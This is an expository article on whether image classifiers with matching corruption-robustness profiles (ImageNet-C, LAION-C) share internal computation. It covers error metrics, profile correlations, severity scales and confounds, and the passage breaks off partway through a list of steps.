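# Does shared robustness to image corruptions imply shared internal computation in neural networks?

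## The question and the terms it needs

Image classifiers are neural networks that assign a label, such as "toucan" or "school bus", to a photograph. They lose accuracy when the photograph is noisy, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed, and researchers measure these losses with standard sets of corrupted images. Different networks often lose accuracy in much the same pattern. Because the measurements record only the networks' answers, a shared pattern does not by itself show that the networks process images in the same way.

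Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used set of corrupted photographs, and tested several networks on it. Two of these were VGG-19, which passes an image through a plain stack of layers, and ResNet-18, which has shortcuts that carry a signal around some of its layers. For each type of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a network's errors by those of an older network, AlexNet. VGG-19 made 89% as many errors as AlexNet under Gaussian noise, 90% under zoom blur and 75% under fog. The figures for ResNet-18 were 87%, 89% and 78%. On uncorrupted photographs, VGG-19 had an error rate of 27.6% and ResNet-18 had one of 30.2%. These results are hard to tell apart, but pixelation does separate the two networks (102% for VGG-19 against 80% for ResNet-18), so the match depends on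 which corruptions are tested. What can we infer about the internal computation of VGG-19 and ResNet-18 from their similar results under noise, blur and fog?

### Inside an image classifier

A network of this kind is a chain of functions. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write it as

$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)},$$

where each $f^{(l)}$ is a layer that takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next layer. The first layer receives the pixel values. The last returns one score per category, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer. A layer consists of units, and the number that a unit puts out for a given image is its activation. Training adjusts the weights inside the layers, step by step, until the answers on a large collection of labelled photographs are mostly right. Nobody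 writes the intermediate steps by hand, so somebody who wants to know what they are has to investigate the finished network.

A layer's representation of $N$ images is a table with $N$ rows and $D$ columns that records the activation of each of the layer's $D$ units on each image. For a thousand photographs, the layer just before the category scores gives a table of 1,000 by 512 in ResNet-18 and 1,000 by 4,096 in VGG-19. The columns of the two tables have no natural pairing, so anyone comparing the representations must first decide which differences to ignore.

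A network's input-output function is the mapping from every possible image to the network's output. A test measures only part of this function, because it uses a finite set of images. Even a complete record of the function would not show which steps the network takes to compute it. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, illustrate this with two different sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort. Both return the same sorted list for any input, so their input-output functions are identical, but Quicksort splits the list around a chosen element and sorts the two sides, while Mergesort sorts two halves and then interleaves them.

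### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

A corruption is a change to an image, such as noise, blur or compression, that does not depend on any particular network. Its severity is the strength of the change. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) counts a network as robust to a corruption when it performs about as well on images with that corruption as on clean ones.

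An adversarial perturbation is a small change that somebody optimises to make one particular network fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast in two formulas. Corruption robustness is an average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big],$$

the probability that the network $f$ gives the correct label $y$ to an image $x$ after a corruption $c$, averaged over a set $C$ of corruptions. Adversarial robustness is a minimum,

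$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}(f(x+\delta) = y),$$

the accuracy that survives the worst additive change $\delta$ whose size stays under a small budget $b$.

The difference between corruptions and adversarial perturbations matters for comparing networks. A foggy photograph is the same test for VGG-19 and ResNet-18 because the fog was added without reference to either network. An adversarial perturbation built against VGG-19 targets that network's weaknesses. Networks' scores on corrupted images are therefore comparable, but whether similar scores indicate similar internal computation is a separate question.

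### Four ways in which two networks can be alike

Two networks are similar in the coarsest sense when their corruption profiles match. A network's corruption profile is the list of its error rates, one for each corruption type. ImageNet-C has fifteen types at five severities each, so a profile with one entry per type reduces the network's answers on a very large number of images to fifteen numbers. This discards a lot of information, including which images the network got wrong.

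Comparing the networks image by image restores that information. Suppose two classifiers each label 60 of 100 foggy photographs correctly. Their profiles match on fog, but both could be right on anywhere from 20 to 60 of the same photographs. If they erred independently, one would expect both to be right on 36 photographs and both to be wrong on 16. Counts well above these indicate that the same photographs are hard for both, and researchers score the excess agreement with a measure called error consistency. Two networks that are right and wrong on exactly the same corrupted images must have identical profiles, but the fog example shows that the converse does not hold. An actual comparison of classifiers with people, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), finds that the gap in robustness to image distortions is closing while a gap in image-level consistency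 remains.

Two networks can get exactly the same images right and wrong without sharing an input-output function. If both misclassify a foggy bus, one may label it a barn and the other a whale. As Klabunde and Schumacher point out in their survey, the test images may also have been easy, and networks that agree on easy images can diverge on images unlike those they trained on.

Two layers have similar representations when their activations for the same set of images agree, ignoring differences that the chosen measure treats as irrelevant, such as the order of the units. Comparing representations adds evidence about the stages before the output, which error counts don't measure directly. But according to the survey, functionally similar models may have dissimilar representations. In the other direction, if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer,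 unless the whole discrepancy comes from the final classification layer. Two networks could have nearly the same activations up to that layer and still draw the boundaries between categories in different places.

The most demanding kind of similarity is for two networks to reach their answers through the same causal steps. Two classifiers might both mislabel buses in fog, but for different reasons. In one, the early layers fail to detect the faint edges of the bus, so every later layer works from a poor outline. In the other, the outline survives, but a later layer relies on the texture of the paintwork, which the fog has washed out. This example is invented, but a corruption profile could not rule it out. To tell the two apart, an investigator must find out which activations the answer depends on, usually by changing some of them and observing the output. Even networks that go through the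 same steps may not make exactly the same errors, since slightly different thresholds could make them disagree on borderline images.

### Three readings of "shared internal computation"

When people infer a "shared internal computation" from shared behaviour, they can mean at least three different things by the phrase. Two concern representations, and the third concerns causal steps.

The weakest reading of shared computation is that the two networks hold the same information. Researchers test this with a decoder, a program that tries to recover some property of the image, such as the orientation of an edge, from a layer's activations. If decoders recover the same properties from both networks, the networks share that information. This test is very easy to pass if the decoder is unrestricted, because the pixels contain everything that any layer could extract from them, and a sufficiently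 powerful decoder would succeed on the raw image. Researchers therefore often use only linear decoders, which just take weighted sums of activations. A network may also carry information that it doesn't use to produce its answer, so *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for calling a pattern of activity a representation of something. The content must be reliably decodable from the pattern, and intervening on the pattern must change the system's behaviour in the expected way.

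A stronger reading requires the same geometry. Each image corresponds to a point in a space with one axis per unit, and the geometry of a representation is the set of distances between all pairs of points. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain how this differs from the behaviour of single units. The following example is adapted from one of theirs. Let an angle $\varphi$ represent the orientation of an edge, going from 0 to 360 degrees over the full cycle of orientations, and let two units respond with $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$. The points then lie on a circle. If both responses are shifted by 45 degrees in $\varphi$, each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation, but the points still lie on the same circle and every distance is unchanged, so the geometry is the same. If the second unit's original output is tripled instead,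 the circle becomes an ellipse. Opposite points, which were all 2 apart, are now between 2 and 6 apart, so the geometry has changed. A decoder can still recover the orientation exactly if there is no noise.

The strongest and most natural reading of "shared internal computation" is that the two networks reach their outputs through corresponding internal steps. A standard test for this is the interchange intervention. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to small networks trained on parity, the task of reporting whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd or even number of ones. The network reads the beginning of one string and, separately, the beginning of another, the donor. The investigator overwrites the activations of a few chosen units in the first run with those from the donor run, then lets the network read a common ending. If the network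 now gives the correct answer for the donor's beginning followed by that ending, the chosen units carried the parity of the string so far. All thirty trained networks reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that passed this test, with a success rate above 90%, had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

Whether those thirty networks compute parity in different ways depends on how finely one describes the computation. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. A network that stores the running parity in two units and a network that stores it in three may well implement the same algorithm differently. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a finding of this kind for language models, where larger models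 needed more components to carry out the same procedure. Since hardly any two networks have identical wiring, "corresponding steps" has to mean that the same intermediate quantities appear in both networks and play the same role in producing the answer.

Similar geometry does not guarantee shared computation. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to report two features perfectly, an easy one that depends linearly on the input and a hard one that does not. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over half of the variance in the activations and the hard feature for only about 5%. On a common measure of geometry, the network therefore scored as very similar to networks that computed only the easy feature, although it computed both.

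### Why the inference matters

Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the algorithm that a trained network carries out, usually by isolating the parts that drive some behaviour and then working out what each part does. Sun and Toneva observe that the second stage takes considerable manual effort, which becomes prohibitive for larger models. If researchers could show that a small model and a large one work in the same way, an analysis of the small one would serve for both. For example, on a task of completing a sentence with the right person's name, Sun and Toneva's method rates two language models, with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, as equivalent, which agrees with earlier work that had examined both in detail.

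That method requires reading activations and intervening on the models, whereas a corruption test needs only images, labels and the networks' answers. If matching profiles established a shared internal computation, a researcher who had traced ResNet-18's failures in fog to particular units could expect, from a quick behavioural test alone, to find their counterparts in VGG-19. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) discusses the universality hypothesis, which it traces to Olah and colleagues and which holds that all networks trained for a given task are highly similar. If the hypothesis held generally, insights about one model would carry over to others much more easily. If corruption tests did reveal shared computation, researchers could use them to find where some version of the hypothesis holds.

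Researchers do draw conclusions about the inside of a network from its scores on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that replacing ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121 lowered the average error under corruption from 76.7% to 73.4% of AlexNet's, even though the error on clean images rose from 23.9% to 25.6%. They conclude that DenseNet-type networks have "superior representations", which is a claim about how good the representations are rather than whether different networks share them.

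*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) offers a more direct case. They compared 24 networks that had learned from labelled photographs with eight that had first learned from photographs without labels. Across twelve kinds of image distortion, the second group mostly lost accuracy within the same range as the first, except for the SimCLR family. On line drawings, silhouettes and images with conflicting shape and texture, the two groups also tended to fail on the same items. They took these shared errors as "evidence for similar processing mechanisms". However, all four characteristics they measured were behavioural, and the shared errors came from a different set of images than the twelve distortions. Shared errors may well be evidence, but the phrase doesn't specify how strong that evidence is or which of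 the three readings of a shared mechanism it favours.

The same uncertainty applies to VGG-19 and ResNet-18. If two classifiers have closely matching corruption profiles, how much should that raise our confidence that they hold the same information, arrange it in the same geometry, or go through the same causal steps? The answer depends partly on whether a more ordinary cause, such as similar accuracy on clean images, would have produced the match anyway.

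## How corruption profiles are measured and compared

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying fifteen corruptions, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories. This gives 75 corrupted copies of the set. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic deformation, pixelation and JPEG compression). The rules allow networks to be trained on ordinary photographs and other distortions, but not on these fifteen, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on.

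### From error rates to corruption error

Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the share of images that network $f$ gets wrong at severity $s$ of corruption $c$. Averaging over the severities gives the entries of the network's raw corruption profile. The percentages quoted earlier for VGG-19 and ResNet-18 are corruption errors, which are relative to AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}^{f} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c^{f}.$$

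The second quantity, the mean corruption error, is the benchmark's headline score.

Dividing by AlexNet's error corrects for some corruptions being much harder than others. AlexNet gets 56.5% of the brightened images wrong and 92.3% of those with impulse noise. After the division, it scores 100% on both, and every other network's score is relative to that. This gives more weight to errors on the corruptions AlexNet finds easier. One extra percentage point of error adds about 1.8 points to the corruption error for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even an imaginary one that is always wrong, which would make the score the plain average error. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the plain average and the AlexNet-weighted one.

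The choice of baseline matters more for profiles, because AlexNet's pattern of errors affects every other network's figures. The five VGG and ResNet models in Hendrycks and Dietterich's main table all have their lowest corruption error on brightness, between 57% and 75%. Brightening is a mild corruption, so errors on brightened images stay fairly close to errors on clean ones, where all five networks are far ahead of AlexNet. Their low brightness figures may therefore reflect that lead rather than a shared strength on brightness.

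A second measure therefore subtracts the clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\big)}.$$

The two measures can rank networks very differently. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by 17.2 points, from 43.5% to 60.7%, and VGG-19's by more than 29 points, from 27.6% to about 57%. VGG-19's corruption error is 94%, slightly better than AlexNet's, but its relative corruption error is 172%, much worse. Corruption error is appropriate for comparing how often networks fail on compressed images, and relative corruption error for comparing how much accuracy they lose to compression. The relative measure also depends on clean accuracy, since AlexNet can lose at most 56.5 points, whereas VGG-19 can lose 72.4.

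Any single average discards the corruption profile. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested two networks that process an image at several scales at once, MSDNet and a Multigrid network. Both have a clean error of 24.6%, and their mean corruption errors are nearly equal, at 73.6% for MSDNet and 73.3% for the Multigrid network. Yet the Multigrid network is noticeably better on noisy images. MSDNet must therefore do better on some other corruptions, but identifying them requires the separate error for each corruption.

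### Comparing two profiles

Comparing two profiles first requires choosing which corruptions and severities to include. Using all fifteen corruption types from ImageNet-C counts noise three times and fog once, although the three noise types overlap a good deal. One also has to decide whether to average over each type's five severities or keep all 75 entries.

Both networks then have to be tested on the same image files. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* notes that slightly different versions of the ImageNet-C pipeline are in use. ImageNet-C also stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise has slight compression damage too. Error rates from two papers may therefore differ because the image files differ.

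Each network now has a vector of error rates, and the remaining choice is how to score the similarity of the two vectors. The usual options are a distance, such as the square root of the summed squared differences, and the Pearson correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_c (x_c-\bar x)(y_c-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_c (x_c-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c (y_c-\bar y)^2}}.$$

A correlation ignores the overall level of errors. If one network's error rate were exactly 20 percentage points higher than another's on every corruption, their profiles would correlate perfectly but be far apart in distance.

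Here is an invented example with four corruptions. The pool is a larger group of models, and its row gives their average errors.

| Errors (%) | Noise | Blur | Fog | JPEG | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| Model B | 55 | 52 | 38 | 31 | 44 |
| Pool average | 58 | 51 | 39 | 32 | 45 |
| A minus pool | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| B minus pool | −3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
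| A, adjusted | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| B, adjusted | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Start with the raw profiles. A's deviations from its own mean are 15, 5, −5 and −15, and B's are 11, 8, −6 and −13. The products of the paired deviations sum to 165 + 40 + 30 + 195 = 430, and the squares sum to 500 for A and 390 for B. So

$$r_{\text{raw}} = \frac{430}{\sqrt{500 \times 390}} \approx 0.97.$$

A and B appear to match almost perfectly, mostly because noise is hard and JPEG compression is easy for both, as they are for the other models in the pool. The pool average also falls steadily from noise to JPEG, so nearly any two models would correlate highly.

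An adjusted profile removes the shared part. Subtract the pool's average error on each corruption, then subtract the model's own mean deviation, so that a model which is simply better overall doesn't look special on every corruption:

$$a_c^{f} = \big(E_c^{f} - \bar E_c^{\text{pool}}\big) - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c'} \big(E_{c'}^{f} - \bar E_{c'}^{\text{pool}}\big),$$

where $C$ is the number of corruptions. For A the mean deviation is zero, so nothing changes in the second step. For B it is −1, and taking it away turns −3, 1, −1, −1 into −2, 2, 0, 0. The products of the two adjusted profiles are −4, −2, 0 and 0, which sum to −6, and the squares sum to 10 and 8:

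$$r_{\text{adj}} = \frac{-6}{\sqrt{10 \times 8}} \approx -0.67.$$

Relative to the pool, A is weak on noise and strong on blur, while B is strong on noise and weak on blur. Both correlations are correct. The raw correlation shows that A and B have trouble with the same corruptions, and the adjusted correlation shows that they depart from the usual pattern in nearly opposite ways. The adjusted correlation is the relevant one for finding out whether A and B share something that other networks lack.

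The same thing happens with real networks. Multiplying the published corruption errors of VGG-19 and ResNet-18 by AlexNet's error rates recovers their raw profiles, up to rounding, and these correlate at 0.94. But the raw profiles of AlexNet and ResNet-50 also correlate at 0.89, even though the two networks are almost twenty points apart in clean error. With the seven networks in Hendrycks and Dietterich's table as the pool, the adjusted profiles of VGG-19 and ResNet-18 correlate at about −0.56. Nearly all of this negative correlation comes from their large gap on pixelation. Without pixelation, the raw correlation rises to 0.98 and the adjusted one goes to roughly zero. The high raw correlation between VGG-19 and ResNet-18 is therefore no evidence of anything particular to those two networks.

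Adjusted profiles also have a weakness, because they depend on which models are in the pool. If the pool contains only A and B, each model's deviation is the negative of the other's, so their adjusted correlation is always −1. If $K$ models in a pool have unrelated quirks of equal size, their adjusted profiles correlate at $-1/(K-1)$ on average. For seven networks that is −0.17, so some of the −0.56 is an artefact. This bias is negligible in a pool of fifty models, but if the pool consisted mostly of near-copies of A, A would still look typical and the other models unusual.

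### Chance in the test set and in training

Adjusted deviations are small, often a point or two, so it matters how precisely the error rates are known. With $n$ independent test images and a true error rate $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an error rate of 50%, this is 1.6 points with 1,000 images and 0.2 points with 50,000. If the four columns of the invented example came from 1,000 images each, the adjusted profiles could easily be noise. With all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, the two-point deviations would be real. Testing at five severities does not give five times as many independent images, because each severity uses the same photographs. It is reasonable to resample the photographs at random, keeping all corrupted versions of a photograph together, and recompute the correlation each time to see how much it varies.

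Even with exact error rates, a correlation computed over few corruptions is imprecise. By the standard formula, a correlation of −0.67 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.99 to 0.82 over four corruptions, and from about −0.88 to −0.24 over fifteen. The formula assumes that the corruptions are drawn independently from a larger population. Overlapping corruptions are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

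Using more test images doesn't reduce the variation that comes from training. A network starts from random weights and sees its training images in a random order, so training it again with a different seed gives a somewhat different network. To account for this, researchers can train each architecture several times and compare the correlations between runs of the same architecture with those between architectures. If two ResNet-18s that differ only in their seed have adjusted profiles that correlate at 0.5, then a correlation of 0.45 between a ResNet-18 and a VGG-19 is about as high as one could expect and shouldn't be read as a weak match. Hendrycks and Dietterich's table has only one row per architecture, so it can't show how much of the pixelation gap would remain after retraining.

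### Does similar clean accuracy bring similar profiles?

Hendrycks and Dietterich compared seven networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-50, all trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. They observed that "models with similar clean error rates have fairly similar CEs" (corruption errors), and saw no large shifts in the error on any one type of corruption. They concluded that better accuracy explained most of the improvement in corruption robustness.

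"Fairly similar" is a loose description. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have clean errors of 31.0% and 30.2%, but their corruption errors are 97% and 87% on Gaussian noise, 100% and 85% on JPEG compression, and 107% and 80% on pixelation. The description fits fog (84% and 78%) and zoom blur (91% and 89%) better. The comparison also covers only seven networks, and their clean errors range so widely, from 23.9% to 43.5%, that overall accuracy could outweigh any other differences between them.

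A much larger study, *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023), came to a different result. It tested every distinct architecture in NAS-Bench-201 on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply the same corruptions to images of 32 by 32 pixels. NAS-Bench-201 is a catalogue of small image classifiers that researchers use to test automatic methods of designing networks. The classifiers share one overall layout and differ only in a repeated building block, which has six connections. Each connection can be one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, average pooling, a direct pass-through, or nothing. That makes $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct. Every architecture was trained the same way, for 200 passes through the data with only random flips and crops as augmentation.

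They then ranked the architectures by accuracy on clean images and on each corruption, and compared the rankings with Kendall's coefficient. This is the share of architecture pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. At severity 3 on CIFAR-10-C, they describe the rankings as "mostly uncorrelated", so an architecture's rank under one corruption is usually a poor predictor of its rank under another. They take this as a sign that architecture strongly affects which corruptions a network is sensitive to.

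The two results concern different questions. In a table with a row per model and a column per corruption, comparing two profiles means correlating two rows, whereas Jung and colleagues correlated columns. Rows can correlate at 0.9 because noise is harder than JPEG compression for every model, even when the columns are unrelated. So Jung and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict high raw correlations between profiles. It bears on whether one number, such as clean accuracy, can predict how a model ranks under each corruption, and for these architectures it seems that one number is not enough. Because the order of the networks changes between corruptions, profiles contain information that a single robustness score lacks, which makes them worth comparing.

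It is harder to say how much of the reshuffling is due to architecture, because the study used one trained network per architecture and dataset, which mixes differences between seeds with differences between designs. A rank correlation also gives a reversal between two networks 0.1 points apart the same weight as one between networks 10 points apart, and many pairs must be close among thousands of related designs. Other results in the study suggest a closer link between clean and average corrupted accuracy. When Jung and colleagues used a search method to choose architectures by clean accuracy alone, the chosen architectures averaged 56.9% over all of CIFAR-10-C, compared with 58.6% for the best possible choice. It is also uncertain whether findings on small images extend to photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and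 Surface Variations*, an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, reported that results on 32-by-32 images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones.

### Putting severities on a common scale

All of these comparisons take the benchmark's five severity levels as given, which are algorithm settings chosen in advance. Severity 3 of fog and severity 3 of motion blur share only their position in a list. If one corruption has harsh settings and another has mild ones, the profile partly reflects those choices.

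Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replace the settings with a measure of visible damage. Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) is a formula that estimates how much of the visual information in an original image $x$ survives in a corrupted version $x'$. They define the visual change as

$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \max\big(0,\; 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x')\big),$$

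which is 0 for an intact image and 1 when nothing visible is left. To test a network, they corrupt images with randomly drawn settings, group the results by $\Delta_v$, and compute the accuracy in each group. They fit a smooth curve $s_a(v)$ that can only fall as the damage increases and that starts from the network's clean accuracy. The robustness score is the area under it, $\int_0^1 s_a(v)\,dv$, so every degree of damage gets equal weight.

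ImageNet-C has large gaps on this scale. Shen and colleagues divided the range of $\Delta_v$ into 40 bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered 59% of the range for brightness, 44% for Gaussian noise and 33% for motion blur and glass blur. Almost none of its Gaussian noise images have $\Delta_v$ below 0.5, so it barely measures how well a network handles light noise.

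Filling the gaps changed some comparisons. Two ResNet-50s trained with versions of the robustness method NoisyMix had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but one had a clearly larger area under its curve. For two other ResNet-50s, trained with different mixtures of stylised and ordinary images, the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders. The curves can also cross. Under uniform noise, the larger of two DeiT models (vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate) was more accurate up to $\Delta_v \approx 0.8$ and then fell well below the smaller one. An average over severities could make these two look alike. VIF applies only to changes in pixel values, so the method does not cover geometric changes like elastic deformation.

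A formula for visible damage is still only a guess at how hard an image is to recognise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use people's answers instead. They object to dividing by AlexNet's errors on the ground that the resulting scale reflects the peculiarities of one architecture. Their data are human classifications of photographs under 65 combinations of distortion and level, with four participants for each, and 28 accuracy scores on undistorted images. They convert each accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because the raw accuracies were not normally distributed, and place each condition on the scale with an effect size known as Glass's $\Delta$:

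$$\Delta = \frac{\bar l_{d} - \bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}}.$$

Here $\bar l_d$ and $\bar l_{ud}$ are the mean logits on distorted and undistorted images, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation on undistorted images. Suppose people's logits average 2.94 on undistorted images, or about 95% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a blur lowers the average to 0.85, or about 70% correct, its score is (0.85 − 2.94)/0.5 ≈ −4.2. The scores for all 65 conditions have the same unit because each is divided by $s_{ud}$.

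Xu and colleagues then fitted a mixture of bell curves to the scores. Four groups described them best: a reference group close to undistorted images, a near group, a far group, and an extreme group in which people do no better than guessing. Conditions that look completely different can be similarly hard for people. For example, one level of low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail, is about as hard as one level of high-pass filtering, which removes coarse shading. With four participants per condition, the individual scores must be rough, but the extreme group is still useful because it identifies conditions where a comparison would be meaningless if both systems were guessing.

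Neither scale makes corruptions equally hard for networks. Shen and colleagues found that people do about equally well under Gaussian and uniform noise, while networks do better under uniform noise once the damage is severe. A common scale does separate the choice of test images from the settings of the corruption algorithms. Changing the scale changes which images are selected and how they are weighted in the average, but not a network's accuracy on any particular image. Two profiles that match under one weighting may not match under another.

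### LAION-C and the limits of ImageNet-C

Recalibrating severities can't help when networks have already trained on similar corruptions. Many recent vision models learn from huge web image collections such as LAION, which contain many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found close counterparts of ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION by searching for their names. Strong models also score similarly on ImageNet-C, with average accuracies mostly near or above 60%, and it is unclear whether they are robust in general or have trained on similar images. Two models' corruption profiles could therefore match because both trained on similar web pictures.

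Li and colleagues therefore designed six artificial distortions that hardly ever occur in web images:

- Mosaic rebuilds the photograph out of small pictures of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image and its colour channels sideways.
- Vertical lines redraws it in short, bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with patches of other photographs.
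- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

The test set has 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. Applying six distortions at five levels each gives 131,040 images, which the researchers estimated was enough for a 3% difference between models to be statistically significant. They set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer could only guess. To check that the images could still be classified, they fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 distorted training images. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on images with vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images with stickers, so these images still contained a good deal of usable information.

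The table gives the accuracy of five of the 58 evaluated models on the six distortions, averaged over all levels. The two EVA models are large vision transformers. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are smaller ones that divide the image into patches 16 and 32 pixels wide.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean ImageNet | LAION-C average | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
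| EVA-G | 89.8 | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 |
| EVA02-L | 90.1 | 66.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 93.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.5 | 47.1 | 46.4 | 62.0 | 42.8 | 42.4 | 17.6 | 71.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 85.4 | 36.4 | 36.8 | 35.8 | 35.2 | 37.6 | 19.2 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 |

LAION-C separates the tested models much more than ImageNet-C does. For nine models trained on LAION, Li and colleagues report a standard deviation in accuracy of about 27%, compared with an average standard deviation of about 10% on other test sets of unusual images. They scored the nine models at every intensity level, so part of this spread probably comes from the levels rather than the models. Firmer evidence comes from 40 models that all reached at least 60% on ImageNet-C. Kendall's coefficient between their rankings on the two benchmarks was 0.66,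 so the benchmarks ordered about one pair of models in six differently.

Models with similar clean accuracy can differ widely on corrupted images. In the table, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are 0.1 points apart on clean ImageNet but almost 11 points apart on LAION-C, with a gap of 26 points on glitched images and practically none on stickers. They differ in training images and input resolution as well as patch size, so the table alone doesn't show which of these is responsible. The two EVA models are within a point of each other on both averages, yet EVA-G is 13 points better on stickers and EVA02-L is 7 points better on glitched images.

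## Why profiles agree or differ for reasons other than internal computation

Even if two classifiers compute their answers differently, their corruption profiles can match closely because some corruptions are harder than others, because the classifiers are about equally accurate, or because they trained on similar images. Profiles can also differ for reasons that give little information about how the networks process images, such as the random seed used in training. Most of the experiments on these causes date from 2018 to 2021 and used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Later work has checked only some of their findings.

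### Hard corruptions and accurate models

Some corruptions remove more information from an image than others. Cutting the contrast of an ordinary photograph to one-twentieth reduces its 256 brightness levels to about 13, and no classifier can recover the distinctions lost to rounding. Moderate brightening preserves most of those distinctions, so any two competent classifiers will tend to do worse under a severe loss of contrast than under moderate brightening.

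The effect is large even between very different models. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested ResNet-50 and BiT, a larger network trained first on a huge separate image collection and then on ImageNet. The table gives their average accuracies on clean images and on four ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity.

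| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Brightness | Pixelation | Motion blur | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 60.7 | 19.7 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| BiT | 86.2 | 72.3 | 55.5 | 51.5 | 46.2 |

Ranked by accuracy, the four corruptions fall in the same order for both models, and the two models' accuracies on corrupted images correlate at 0.98. Yet the models differ in size and training images, and their accuracies on motion blur are more than 40 points apart.

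BiT is also better in every column. Models with higher clean accuracy usually make fewer errors under every corruption, but the size of the reduction varies by corruption. BiT's advantage ranges from under 12 points on brightness to 41.5 on motion blur.

Adjusting profiles removes a uniform advantage but not one that grows with difficulty. In a pool of mostly weaker models, two strong models could therefore have similar adjusted profiles simply because both are strong.

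### Fifteen corruptions are fewer than fifteen tests

If a network copes well with Gaussian noise, it will probably cope well with shot noise too. A match on shot noise then adds little to a match on Gaussian noise. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* measures how far two corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$ overlap in this sense, in six steps:

1. Apply $c_1$ to one copy of the training images and $c_2$ to another.
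2. Train three networks with the same architecture and settings: $m_1$ with images corrupted by $c_1$, $m_2$ with images corrupted by $c_2$, and a standard network with clean images only.
3. Apply each corruption to a copy of the test images.
4. Measure the accuracy of all three networks on the clean test images and on both corrupted copies.
5. Divide each network's accuracy on a corruption by its clean accuracy, which gives its robustness score $R_c^m = A_c/A_{\text{clean}}$.
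6. Combine the scores:

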